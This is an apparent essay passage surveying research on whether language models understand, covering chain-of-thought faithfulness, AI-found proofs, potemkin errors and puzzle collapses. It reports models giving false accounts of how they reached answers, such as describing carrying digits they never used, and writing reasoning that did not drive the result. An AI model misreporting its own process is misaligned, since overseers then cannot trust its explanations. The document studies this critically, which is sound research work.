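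Larger models have more room to memorise, but they also tend to generalise better. Queloz and Beckmann review several possible reasons. One is that compact solutions make up a larger share of the possible settings in a bigger network, so training is more likely to find one. Another is that extra capacity lets a model learn procedures for rare tasks, while a smaller model's limited capacity goes to common ones. That would help with rare diseases, but it does not show that a particular model has learned the right procedure for a particular disease.

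Failures in small models generalize less well to current models. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, so its failure is weak evidence about a model that was also trained on physics textbooks, though that model may not use Newton's law either. The balance between good and crude mechanisms probably generalizes least well, because it depends on the training data, the size of the model and the task. Nobody can work out from GPT-2 how much of a current model's medical skill depends on shortcuts.

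The diagnosis diagram explains how a model produced a few words, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers, and those words may not show how it reached the answer. The extra steps can help a model use abilities it already has. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues found in 2026 that the typical moves of a reasoning model, such as planning, checking and backtracking, were already present in the model it was trained from. When the researchers steered the original model towards the right move at the right time, most of the performance gap between the two models disappeared. In reasoning models, a crude mechanism that determines a single step may matter less, because a later step can correct its errors.

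As Keller and Eisenmann say, interpretability methods are still far from explaining everything that language models do. But they can be useful without doing so. A hospital, for example, might only want to know whether a model's thyroid diagnoses depend on features that represent the disease or on something like the name of the clinic. Several leading developers now include some evidence of this kind in the reports they publish with new models. Without it, users can only test a model from outside, by changing the details of a case and seeing whether the answer changes.

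## Do written reasoning and correct proofs show understanding?

When asked about the patient with Graves' disease, a reasoning model may write several pages before it answers, proposing a diagnosis, identifying a symptom that doesn't fit and revising the diagnosis. If those pages recorded how it reached the answer, readers could tell from them whether it had worked the case out or recalled it, without examining the network itself. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and they call it *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Several experiments suggest that much of it is not faithful.

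### Mazes solved with the wrong notes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of the written steps matters. They work in computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. They chose mazes because a program can check every step of a maze search, but no program can do this for pages of English.

Each maze was a grid of 30 × 30 squares. A standard search method called A* explores outwards from the start and always continues from the square *n* with the lowest value of

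$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g* is the distance travelled so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance left. The researchers ran A* on 500,000 mazes and wrote out every square it considered. They then trained a small network from scratch to read a maze, write a search record like these and give a path. For a second network, they shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the search record of some other maze and its own correct path. They did all this with two kinds of maze, and tested each network on 1,000 new ones:

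| What the network learned to write before the path | Correct paths, branching mazes | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | – |
| A search record for the same maze | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| A search record for a different maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The networks trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were solving, but they still found more paths. The researchers also trained the networks further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On the cave-like mazes, the network trained on proper records went from 56 to 89 per cent correct, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

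Written steps can help a network a great deal even when they don't mean what they appear to mean. Why they help is unclear, though the extra text gives the network more computation before it answers. In 2024, researchers found that strings of dots could sometimes replace a chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*.

These results do not by themselves show that the chains of thought of large models are meaningless too. The maze networks that wrote irrelevant notes had been trained to do so. When networks trained on proper records solved familiar branching mazes, 98 per cent of their correct paths came with a valid search. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, this fell to about 52 per cent. Valmeekam and colleagues did get broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3 8B, an existing language model,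 on the same mazes. But a network can evidently solve a maze without useful notes, and that may not be true of harder problems.

### Steps that change nothing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, studied the chains of thought that existing models write on ordinary mathematics questions. To score a step, they slightly changed the numbers in it, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step could lead the model to the answer with little help. The score is the average size of the two effects:

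$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

The researchers called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less, meaning it changed the model's confidence by no more than half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and asked again, it did almost as well.

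Some of these steps may not count against the model. A doctor who rereads a blood test and finds what she expected has also taken a step that changes nothing. And a step can seem to have no effect because the model noticed a tampered number and ignored it. Other failures are harder to excuse. The researchers put errors into a model's earlier working but left in a correct check, written by the model, that should have exposed them. Sometimes the model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer. When they altered its internal values to make it attend to the check, it corrected itself in up to about half of these cases.

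Even in Qwen's case, about 40 per cent of the steps affected the answer, and some steps in other models had very large effects. But these steps are mixed in with ones that don't affect the answer, and a reader can't tell which are which by reading them.

### Carrying the one

A model can also describe its own method wrongly. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, then adding the tens. The paper found no sign that the model had done this. Presumably it learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add in whatever way helped it predict the next word.

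The model may still understand addition, although this is often presented as evidence that it doesn't. Its explanation correctly shows why the answer is 95, and a child who gave it would get full marks. It is false only as a report of what the model did. People misreport their own thinking too. A doctor who recognised Graves' disease from a patient's face might sincerely say that she worked it out from the pulse and the tremor, and she would still understand thyroid disease.

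This mismatch means that a model's explanation can't serve as a guarantee. Carrying digits works for numbers of any length, but the method the model actually used might not, so a sound explanation of one sum gives little reason to trust the next. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that the same gap appears in engineering tasks, in both directions. When language models tuned a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, their changes often worked even though they were wrong about why. When they adjusted the training settings of other AI systems, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were equally coherent in both cases. The study covered only two tasks and had a wide margin of error, so it doesn't show how common either failure is.

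### A poker player's stated decision

Some of the unfaithfulness that researchers measure comes from how they measure it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and checked whether they made the move they had chosen in their reasoning. When a simple program extracted that choice by searching for phrases like "should raise", Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to contradict itself 26 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22 per cent. When the models wrote their decision on a separate labelled line, the rates fell to 0.7 and 1.8 per cent. Most of the apparent contradictions were extraction errors, caused by sentences that mentioned several possible moves before choosing one.

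Wang does not extend this to published measurements of faithfulness, which mostly use other methods. The test also measures something different from Zhao's. A model could act on its stated decision every time even if it had made that decision before writing anything.

Wang also found that Claude's decisions sometimes contradicted its reasoning. In one hand, Claude estimated a 42 per cent chance of winning and stated a rule that it should raise if the chance was above about 22 per cent. It then called, describing its hand as marginal. All but one of 218 such departures were more cautious than its rule. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically halved the rate of departures, so it could evidently do the comparison. This is a real fault, but readers can see it in the chain of thought, which they can't do in the addition case.

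### Retrieval or reasoning

Kambhampati thinks that reasoning models do what he calls *approximate retrieval*. He told Quanta Magazine that this lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the chain of thought works like muttering to yourself to jog your memory, and the words hardly matter as long as they make the right continuation more likely. Models improve fastest at mathematics and programming because a computer can check answers there, which gives developers an endless supply of examples to reward. His group's position paper is titled *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025).

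Sébastien Bubeck, who now works at OpenAI, told the magazine that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could see this by reading its chain of thought. He dismissed some of the best-known results against this view as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

Reading the chain of thought can't show whether the model understands the subject, because a model trained on human writing will produce human-sounding steps whatever is going on inside it, as the addition case shows. Also, instead of the original text, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

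Kambhampati's theory explains the mazes and the dots well, but it explains long problems less well. A language model processes each word through a fixed number of layers, and a result worked out in one layer is available to later words only in higher layers. A model working through a long argument in which every step depends on the one before therefore soon runs out of layers. To continue, it has to write down intermediate results, which it can then process again from the first layer. Dots cannot carry a result from one step to the next. So the harder the problem, the more of the computation has to pass through the text, even if much of the surrounding text is unnecessary.

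Merullo's experiment also counts against pure retrieval. If all reasoning were retrieval, the model's logic should have failed along with its memory for text and facts, but it mostly didn't. Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" might still cover retrieving a method and fitting it to a new problem. If it does, he and Bubeck may disagree mainly about what to call this process, since people do it too.

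### Proofs that nobody had found

Research mathematics is the hardest case for sceptics, because the model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody knew. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Well-chosen grids give slightly more than a fixed multiple of *n*. Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better, or more exactly that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs eventually stays below

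$$n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved this, in what Quanta Magazine describes as a single attempt.

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture which implies that the number of primes below *x* never differs from a known smooth formula by much more than √*x*. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification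 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean has a small core program that accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the final statement is the one they meant to prove. If it is, the theorem is true whether a mathematician, a model or a random process produced the steps. Because the check doesn't depend on where the steps came from, it can't show whether whatever wrote the proof understood it.

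The difficulty of finding the proof is better evidence of understanding. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that searching through all possible proofs is usually hopelessly slow. If a proof had only 100 steps, with ten possible moves at each, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> sequences to try. A checker can only test the proofs it is given, so a model that finds a long proof must be able to tell which lines of argument are promising, even on a problem that nobody who wrote its training data had solved. That ability would be a large part of functional understanding in mathematics.

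These successes also count against the idea that the models only retrieve what they have read. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg (2026) says in *Mathematics and AI* that a key reason for them is that the models have taken in the entire corpus of past mathematics, which no person can do. She is probably right, and a model that knows every technique may need less ingenuity than a person to find the right combination. But mathematicians also combine known techniques, and we don't usually take that as a sign that they don't understand the techniques. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness, or who agrees with Searle that symbols have no meaning of their own, can accept all of this and still deny that the models understand mathematics.

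### A miracle in three variables

A result can be easy to check and still very hard to understand. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take each point to another point by means of polynomials. Suppose that such a map never folds or crushes space near any point, so that close to each point it can be undone. The conjecture was that it can then be undone everywhere, which means that no two points ever land in the same place. In 2026, the AI model Fable produced a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. It takes the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with coordinates

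$$(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$

$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$

$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

Two calculations are enough to refute the conjecture. Anyone who knows school algebra can check that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A slightly longer calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant, which would be zero wherever the map flattened space, is −2 everywhere.

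But it doesn't explain why the map works, and Tao says that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have had up to 1,329 nonconstant terms, and all of them have to cancel. A polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find the map by brute force. Somebody later explained the counterexample geometrically. Tao then rewrote that explanation for himself so that it needed fewer miracles, which is what he means by "digestion".

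Before the digestion, a mathematician could be certain that the conjecture was false and have almost no idea why. A doctor who has only memorised that Graves' disease makes the eyes bulge is in roughly the same position. The formula on its own wouldn't help much with related questions, such as whether a similar counterexample exists in two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open. Nobody can tell from the formula whether Fable had found the geometry or reached the polynomials some other way.

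### Whose understanding is missing

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a person who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, and other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the idea and connecting it with others, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists complain that companies now often rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly, isolating the new methods, or citing the earlier work they depend on.

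The medallists are worried about what *people* understand. They do not claim that the models don't understand mathematics, and they even write of "AI-conceived ideas". A model might fully understand a proof that teaches mathematicians nothing, or it might produce a formula that teaches them a great deal without understanding any of it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as normally conferring certainty and imparting understanding, but checking a proof in Lean can provide the certainty without the understanding.

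The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people can't collect answers and leave the understanding to machines, because without understanding they can't work out what to ask. This seems right for research, but the argument is weaker for someone who only needs to know whether a particular theorem holds.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, says in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that mathematicians have always varied, and that some, himself included, want understanding mainly to solve problems. But he agrees that people learn from attempting a proof. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began listing the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. For 1, 8, 27, 64, the differences are 7, 19, 37, then 12, 18, then 6. He noticed that repeating this for *n*th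 powers always ends in a constant, *n*!. He never proved the theorem, but when a teacher later covered such sequences, he understood them much better for having tried. A student who gets the proof from a model misses what they would have learned by attempting it.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before. Many people wrote the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The comparison is only partly fair, because each section of that classification had an author who could answer questions about it.

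Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, which appeared five days after the 17-million-line original and gives people interpreting it a shorter starting point. This looks like progress if understanding is compression, but fewer lines of Lean do not necessarily make a proof clearer, just as rewriting all of logic with the single connective ↑ doesn't make logic clearer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a report, co-written by the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska, that distinguishes code the checker accepts from code that people can read and reuse.

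### Passing the understanding on

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), by the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues, builds on Henk de Regt's account of understanding as skill in using a theory. It also proposes that a machine has scientific understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. In the paper's test, a human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and student separately in a range of new contexts. The teacher passes if the referee can't tell their explanations apart in quality.

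The test is better than simply asking a model for an explanation, which can sound good without showing understanding. The carrying-the-one story sounded good, and so would a recited account of the immune disorder in Graves' disease. Here, the student has to use what the teacher said to answer questions that the teacher did not prepare. The test examines both teacher and student because the student's success alone would not show that the teacher understands. A student can come to understand thyroid disease from a textbook, and could also do so by listening to a less clever doctor who had memorised the textbook without understanding it.

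By this standard, the Jacobian formula does not show that Fable understood anything, because Fable gave only the result and people later worked out an explanation. Nor is it evidence against Fable, since nobody had asked it to teach. For a proof, the referee might ask which step would fail without a particular assumption, or whether the method could solve a related problem. These are the mathematical versions of asking what would change if the patient's eyes were normal.

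Failing Krenn's test would be weaker evidence than passing it, because plenty of good mathematicians teach badly. An AI model might also represent a subject accurately but in a way too complicated for any person to learn, which would count against it in the test. The test therefore measures understanding that people can share, and it can't detect consciousness or satisfy Searle. It is still a usefully demanding test of functional understanding, because a teacher has to notice where a student's reasoning has gone wrong, and models that write good arguments do not always spot bad ones.

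## What do errors that a human expert would not make show?

A model can also explain an idea well and then fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when it tried to write in that scheme, it used words that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not. A person might fail at any one of these tasks, but someone who can explain the scheme and hear that two words don't rhyme would normally pick another word.

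The researchers call this kind of error a *potemkin*, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A system commits a potemkin when it makes an error on a concept after passing the questions that would show a human understood it.

### Why exams work on people

An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that these are enough to test people, who misunderstand things in only a few, structured ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can reveal the mistake.

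To make this exact, they let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

$$f: X \to \{0,1\}$$

that gives 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the others. Exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *F<sub>h</sub>* be the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* for which

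$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

In other words, a person who gets everything in the keystone *S* right must have the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but differs elsewhere. Each string on which they differ is a potemkin.

Suppose that medical students only ever misunderstand Graves' disease in two ways, by thinking it means any overactive thyroid or any bulging of the eyes. A keystone exam then needs only two patients, one with a leaking thyroid and normal eyes, and one whose eye bulges because of a tumour behind it. A student who says that neither has Graves' disease passes. A model could also pass and still have a misconception that no student has, such as that the disease occurs only when the case notes mention weight loss first.

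An exam made for people is a valid test of a model if the model misunderstands concepts only in ways that people also do. Otherwise, the model's score still predicts how it will do on similar exams, but not how well it will use the concepts elsewhere.

Under this definition, even one wrong answer makes *f* different from *f*\*, so a specialist who misjudged a single borderline case would not count as having the concept. People usually allow for slips, which is why Millière and Buckner distinguish performance from competence.

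### Defining a concept without being able to use it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used definitions as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, to generate an example that met certain conditions, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

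The potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The rates for generating and editing are ordinary error rates. For classifying, the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing, because a model that guessed on yes-or-no questions would get half of them wrong. The models therefore got about 27.5 per cent of the classifications wrong, and this is the figure comparable with the other two rates.

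These are a lot of errors for systems that had just given correct definitions, but a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding. The doctor who memorised a case of Graves' disease could memorise its definition too. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an essay on the website LessWrong, objects that students often learn definitions they cannot apply, and that the researchers tested no people, which leaves the human potemkin rate unknown. The essay's guess is that the human rate would be lower than 20 to 30 per cent. That seems right for rhymes but is less clear for the psychological biases, where the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled these posts, but a sensible person could disagree with some of the labels.

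Mancoridis and colleagues tried harder keystones, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed these were only modestly more likely to answer ten more questions without a mistake. But that is a demanding standard, since someone who is right 95 per cent of the time has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

Another of their tests does not compare models with humans. They asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. A system that calls the same pair of words a rhyme on one occasion and not on another strictly has no single interpretation *f* of rhyme, not even an alien one. This fits the evidence that many mechanisms inside a model can each produce an answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning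 model, contradicted itself only about 1.5 per cent of the time. But when models wrote and answered their own follow-up questions to a benchmark and then graded the answers, about a third of o3-mini's grades were wrong, compared with under a quarter of GPT-4o's.

### Bad reasoning with the right answer

All of those models date from 2024 or early 2025. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found a related weakness in much newer ones, which solve mathematics problems far better than they mark other people's solutions. The researchers took problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning without changing the final answer. They did this in four ways:

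- removing a fact from the problem that the solution relied on;
- shuffling the steps;
- deleting an essential step;
- replacing the reasoning with a circular argument that merely asserted the answer.

Nine models solved the original problems and marked the damaged solutions from 0 to 3. The instructions said to deduct marks for such flaws and gave six examples. The researchers counted a flaw as caught if the solution got less than full marks. They also gave similar tasks to 195 American adults recruited online.

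| | Problems solved | Flawed solutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o1 | at least 94.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | 83.4% |
| People | 80.8% | 74.5% |

Claude Fable 5 was the best of the nine models. When both the reasoning and the final answer were wrong, every model caught at least 97.4 per cent of the bad solutions.

The people were not experts and saw only primary-school problems, while the models also marked harder problems and did worse on those. The table therefore doesn't show whether Fable 5 marks better than an ordinary person, and it has no data on mathematicians. The difference between solving and marking is more informative. People did about six percentage points worse at catching flaws than at solving problems, while Fable 5 did at least 11 points worse and GPT-5 at least 43.

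People make some of these errors too. All the models did poorly at noticing a deleted step, but people did little better than chance, and many teachers would accept a solution that skipped an obvious step. The paper's main example of a model excusing bad reasoning is also debatable. In the problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and simply gives the answer as 20 trucks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote this equation, but the student did write that 20, when doubled to give the cars, completes the set of 60, which is more or less the equation in words.

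Errors on arguments with shuffled steps are better evidence. A marker who follows an argument line by line should notice when a step uses a number before it has been calculated, but many of the models failed to detect this.

Sun and colleagues think that models often solve the problem themselves, see that their answer matches the one given, and then overlook or excuse flaws in the reasoning. They call this *answer confirmation bias*. The models' chains of thought often show this pattern, but a chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its conclusion, so the researchers also examined the internal values of four models that make them available.

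They trained a probe to tell from these values whether the reasoning in a solution was sound. In OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89 per cent of the time on solutions that the model had marked correctly. On flawed solutions that the model had marked as sound, the probe did worse than chance. As the model worked through one of these, the probe's estimate that the reasoning was sound started near 50 per cent and rose above 80 per cent just before the model gave its verdict.

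This probe was trained only on cases in which the model's verdict was correct, so it may have learned to predict the verdict rather than to detect sound reasoning. If so, it would fail whenever the model was fooled. A second probe, trained on the fooled cases too, still did about as well as guessing on them. This suggests that the model failed to represent the flaw in any form that a simple probe could detect, rather than noticing the flaw and ignoring it.

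The researchers also tested whether the right answer was causing the mistake. They changed the final number in a flawed solution by one, say from 20 to 21, and recorded the model's internal values at that number. They then inserted these values while the model read the original solution. This made the model reject a solution it had previously accepted in 52 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

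So the answer clearly affects the verdict. A careful marker would also reject a solution with a wrong answer, so this alone doesn't show that a right answer hides bad reasoning. But the models' written explanations changed too, and far more of them now identified a flaw in the reasoning. Another language model classified these explanations, and it agreed with human classifiers 74 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias comes from training that rewards right answers regardless of the reasoning.

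### None of the other answers

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with medical exam questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A doctor who has worked out that a patient has Graves' disease will see that it isn't listed and choose "none", while one who has memorised answers may pick whichever option looks most like the one he remembers.

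All six models did worse on the altered questions:

| Model | Correct before, out of 68 | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Bedi and colleagues say that a model which really reasoned should have done equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning had not changed. This is only partly true, because the altered version is harder even though the diagnosis is the same. A candidate has to be confident that every other option is wrong, rather than just recognise the best one. Many medical students would probably lose some marks too, though no people took the test. The added difficulty might explain the six answers DeepSeek-R1 lost, but it is a much less likely explanation for the 25 that GPT-4o lost.

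DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost the fewest answers and were the only reasoning models, so newer models may well do better. Ordinary exam scores can't confirm this. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6 and 97.2 per cent on Japan's national medical exam, but o3-mini also scored about 96 per cent on Bedi's questions before the change, and it still lost answers afterwards.

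### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down came from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least

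$$2^n - 1$$

moves, but the same simple procedure works for any number of disks. Someone who understands the procedure for five disks should, with patience, be able to carry it out for ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but began to fail at around eight disks. Other models also collapsed at some level of difficulty, and near that point they wrote less, even though they had plenty of space left. Surprisingly, giving the models the procedure for solving the puzzle barely helped. In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs can cross in only 11 moves, but Claude usually made a mistake by the fourth.

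*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a rebuttal that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, appeared within days. It pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The Apple team had counted the models' answers to these impossible puzzles as failures. The team later removed the impossible puzzles and replied that the models had already failed at three pairs.

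Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi measured how much a model would write. When he asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The Apple team answered that the first mistake usually came early, at about move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled once there were about eight disks, so length was not the whole problem. The same model reliably solved the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but often failed with five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves far fewer safe moves.

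Models can also write programs that solve the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues reply that using tools well doesn't show understanding, and cite the Chinese Room. But being able to state a general procedure is part of functional understanding, and we would still say that a mathematician understood the puzzle if she made a mistake at move 40. A better objection is that the program is a standard exercise, so the models could have remembered it.

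A sudden collapse is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is

$$p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would solve the puzzle in 88 per cent of attempts with seven disks, 36 per cent with ten and less than 2 per cent with twelve, even though its grasp of the puzzle stays the same. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report sharp collapses on nine puzzles, with models that include GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They interpret the sharpness as a sign of pattern matching rather than real reasoning, but they also give the formula behind these percentages, which predicts a sharp collapse whether or not the model is reasoning.

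But a constant rate of slips doesn't fully explain these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, but after move 100 with ten. If slips were equally likely on every move, the number of disks should not affect when the first one comes.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy for a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places, and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. These moves mostly differed from model to model, so they were not simply the hardest in the puzzle. A model often got them right when asked to work out the next eight moves instead of one. With this method, o4-mini could solve the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side, but it failed beyond 11 when working one move at a time.

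Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem that the Apple team described. Utsho and colleagues tested only older models, so their results don't contradict him. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also provides some positive evidence. It reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro does well on block-stacking puzzles, even disguised ones, and writes more as the plans get longer rather than giving up.

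### From an error to a lack of understanding

The argument from brittleness is that a model does not understand a subject if it makes an error that nobody who understood the subject would make. This premise about what nobody would do comes from experience with people. Mancoridis and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's correct answers mean what they would mean in a person, and the same warning applies to its mistakes. If a student defined a rhyme scheme but couldn't produce a rhyme, a teacher would conclude that the student had memorized the definition. The same answers from a model might have that explanation or a different one.

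Even in human experts, a surprising error does not reliably show a lack of understanding. In 2013, the psychologist Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. One scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a typical growth, and 20 of the radiologists did not report seeing it. They were looking for something else, and nobody concluded that they did not understand lungs, even though an outsider might expect anyone who understood lung scans to notice a gorilla.

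Some of the models' errors also resemble human ones. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* sorts mistakes on medical questions into types such as anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first thing one learns about a patient. In one illustration, a model makes a mistake that a hurried doctor could also make. A patient with a history of epilepsy collapses, and the model diagnoses a seizure although the heart tracing shows a dangerous block.

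An error that really is strange may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability and didn't use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities in small models. They used stories like one in which a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was right 99.4 per cent of the time about what the characters knew or believed, but only 28.9 per cent of the time when predicting what they would do, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy on these predictions to 63.2 per cent.

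The model seems to have some understanding of other people, but it is patchy. It improved a lot after a reminder of information it already had, which should not happen if it had no idea how beliefs affect behaviour. Even with the reminder, it was wrong more than a third of the time. Giving it a worked example instead raised the accuracy of its predictions to 66 per cent, but made it worse at judging whether the character had acted reasonably.

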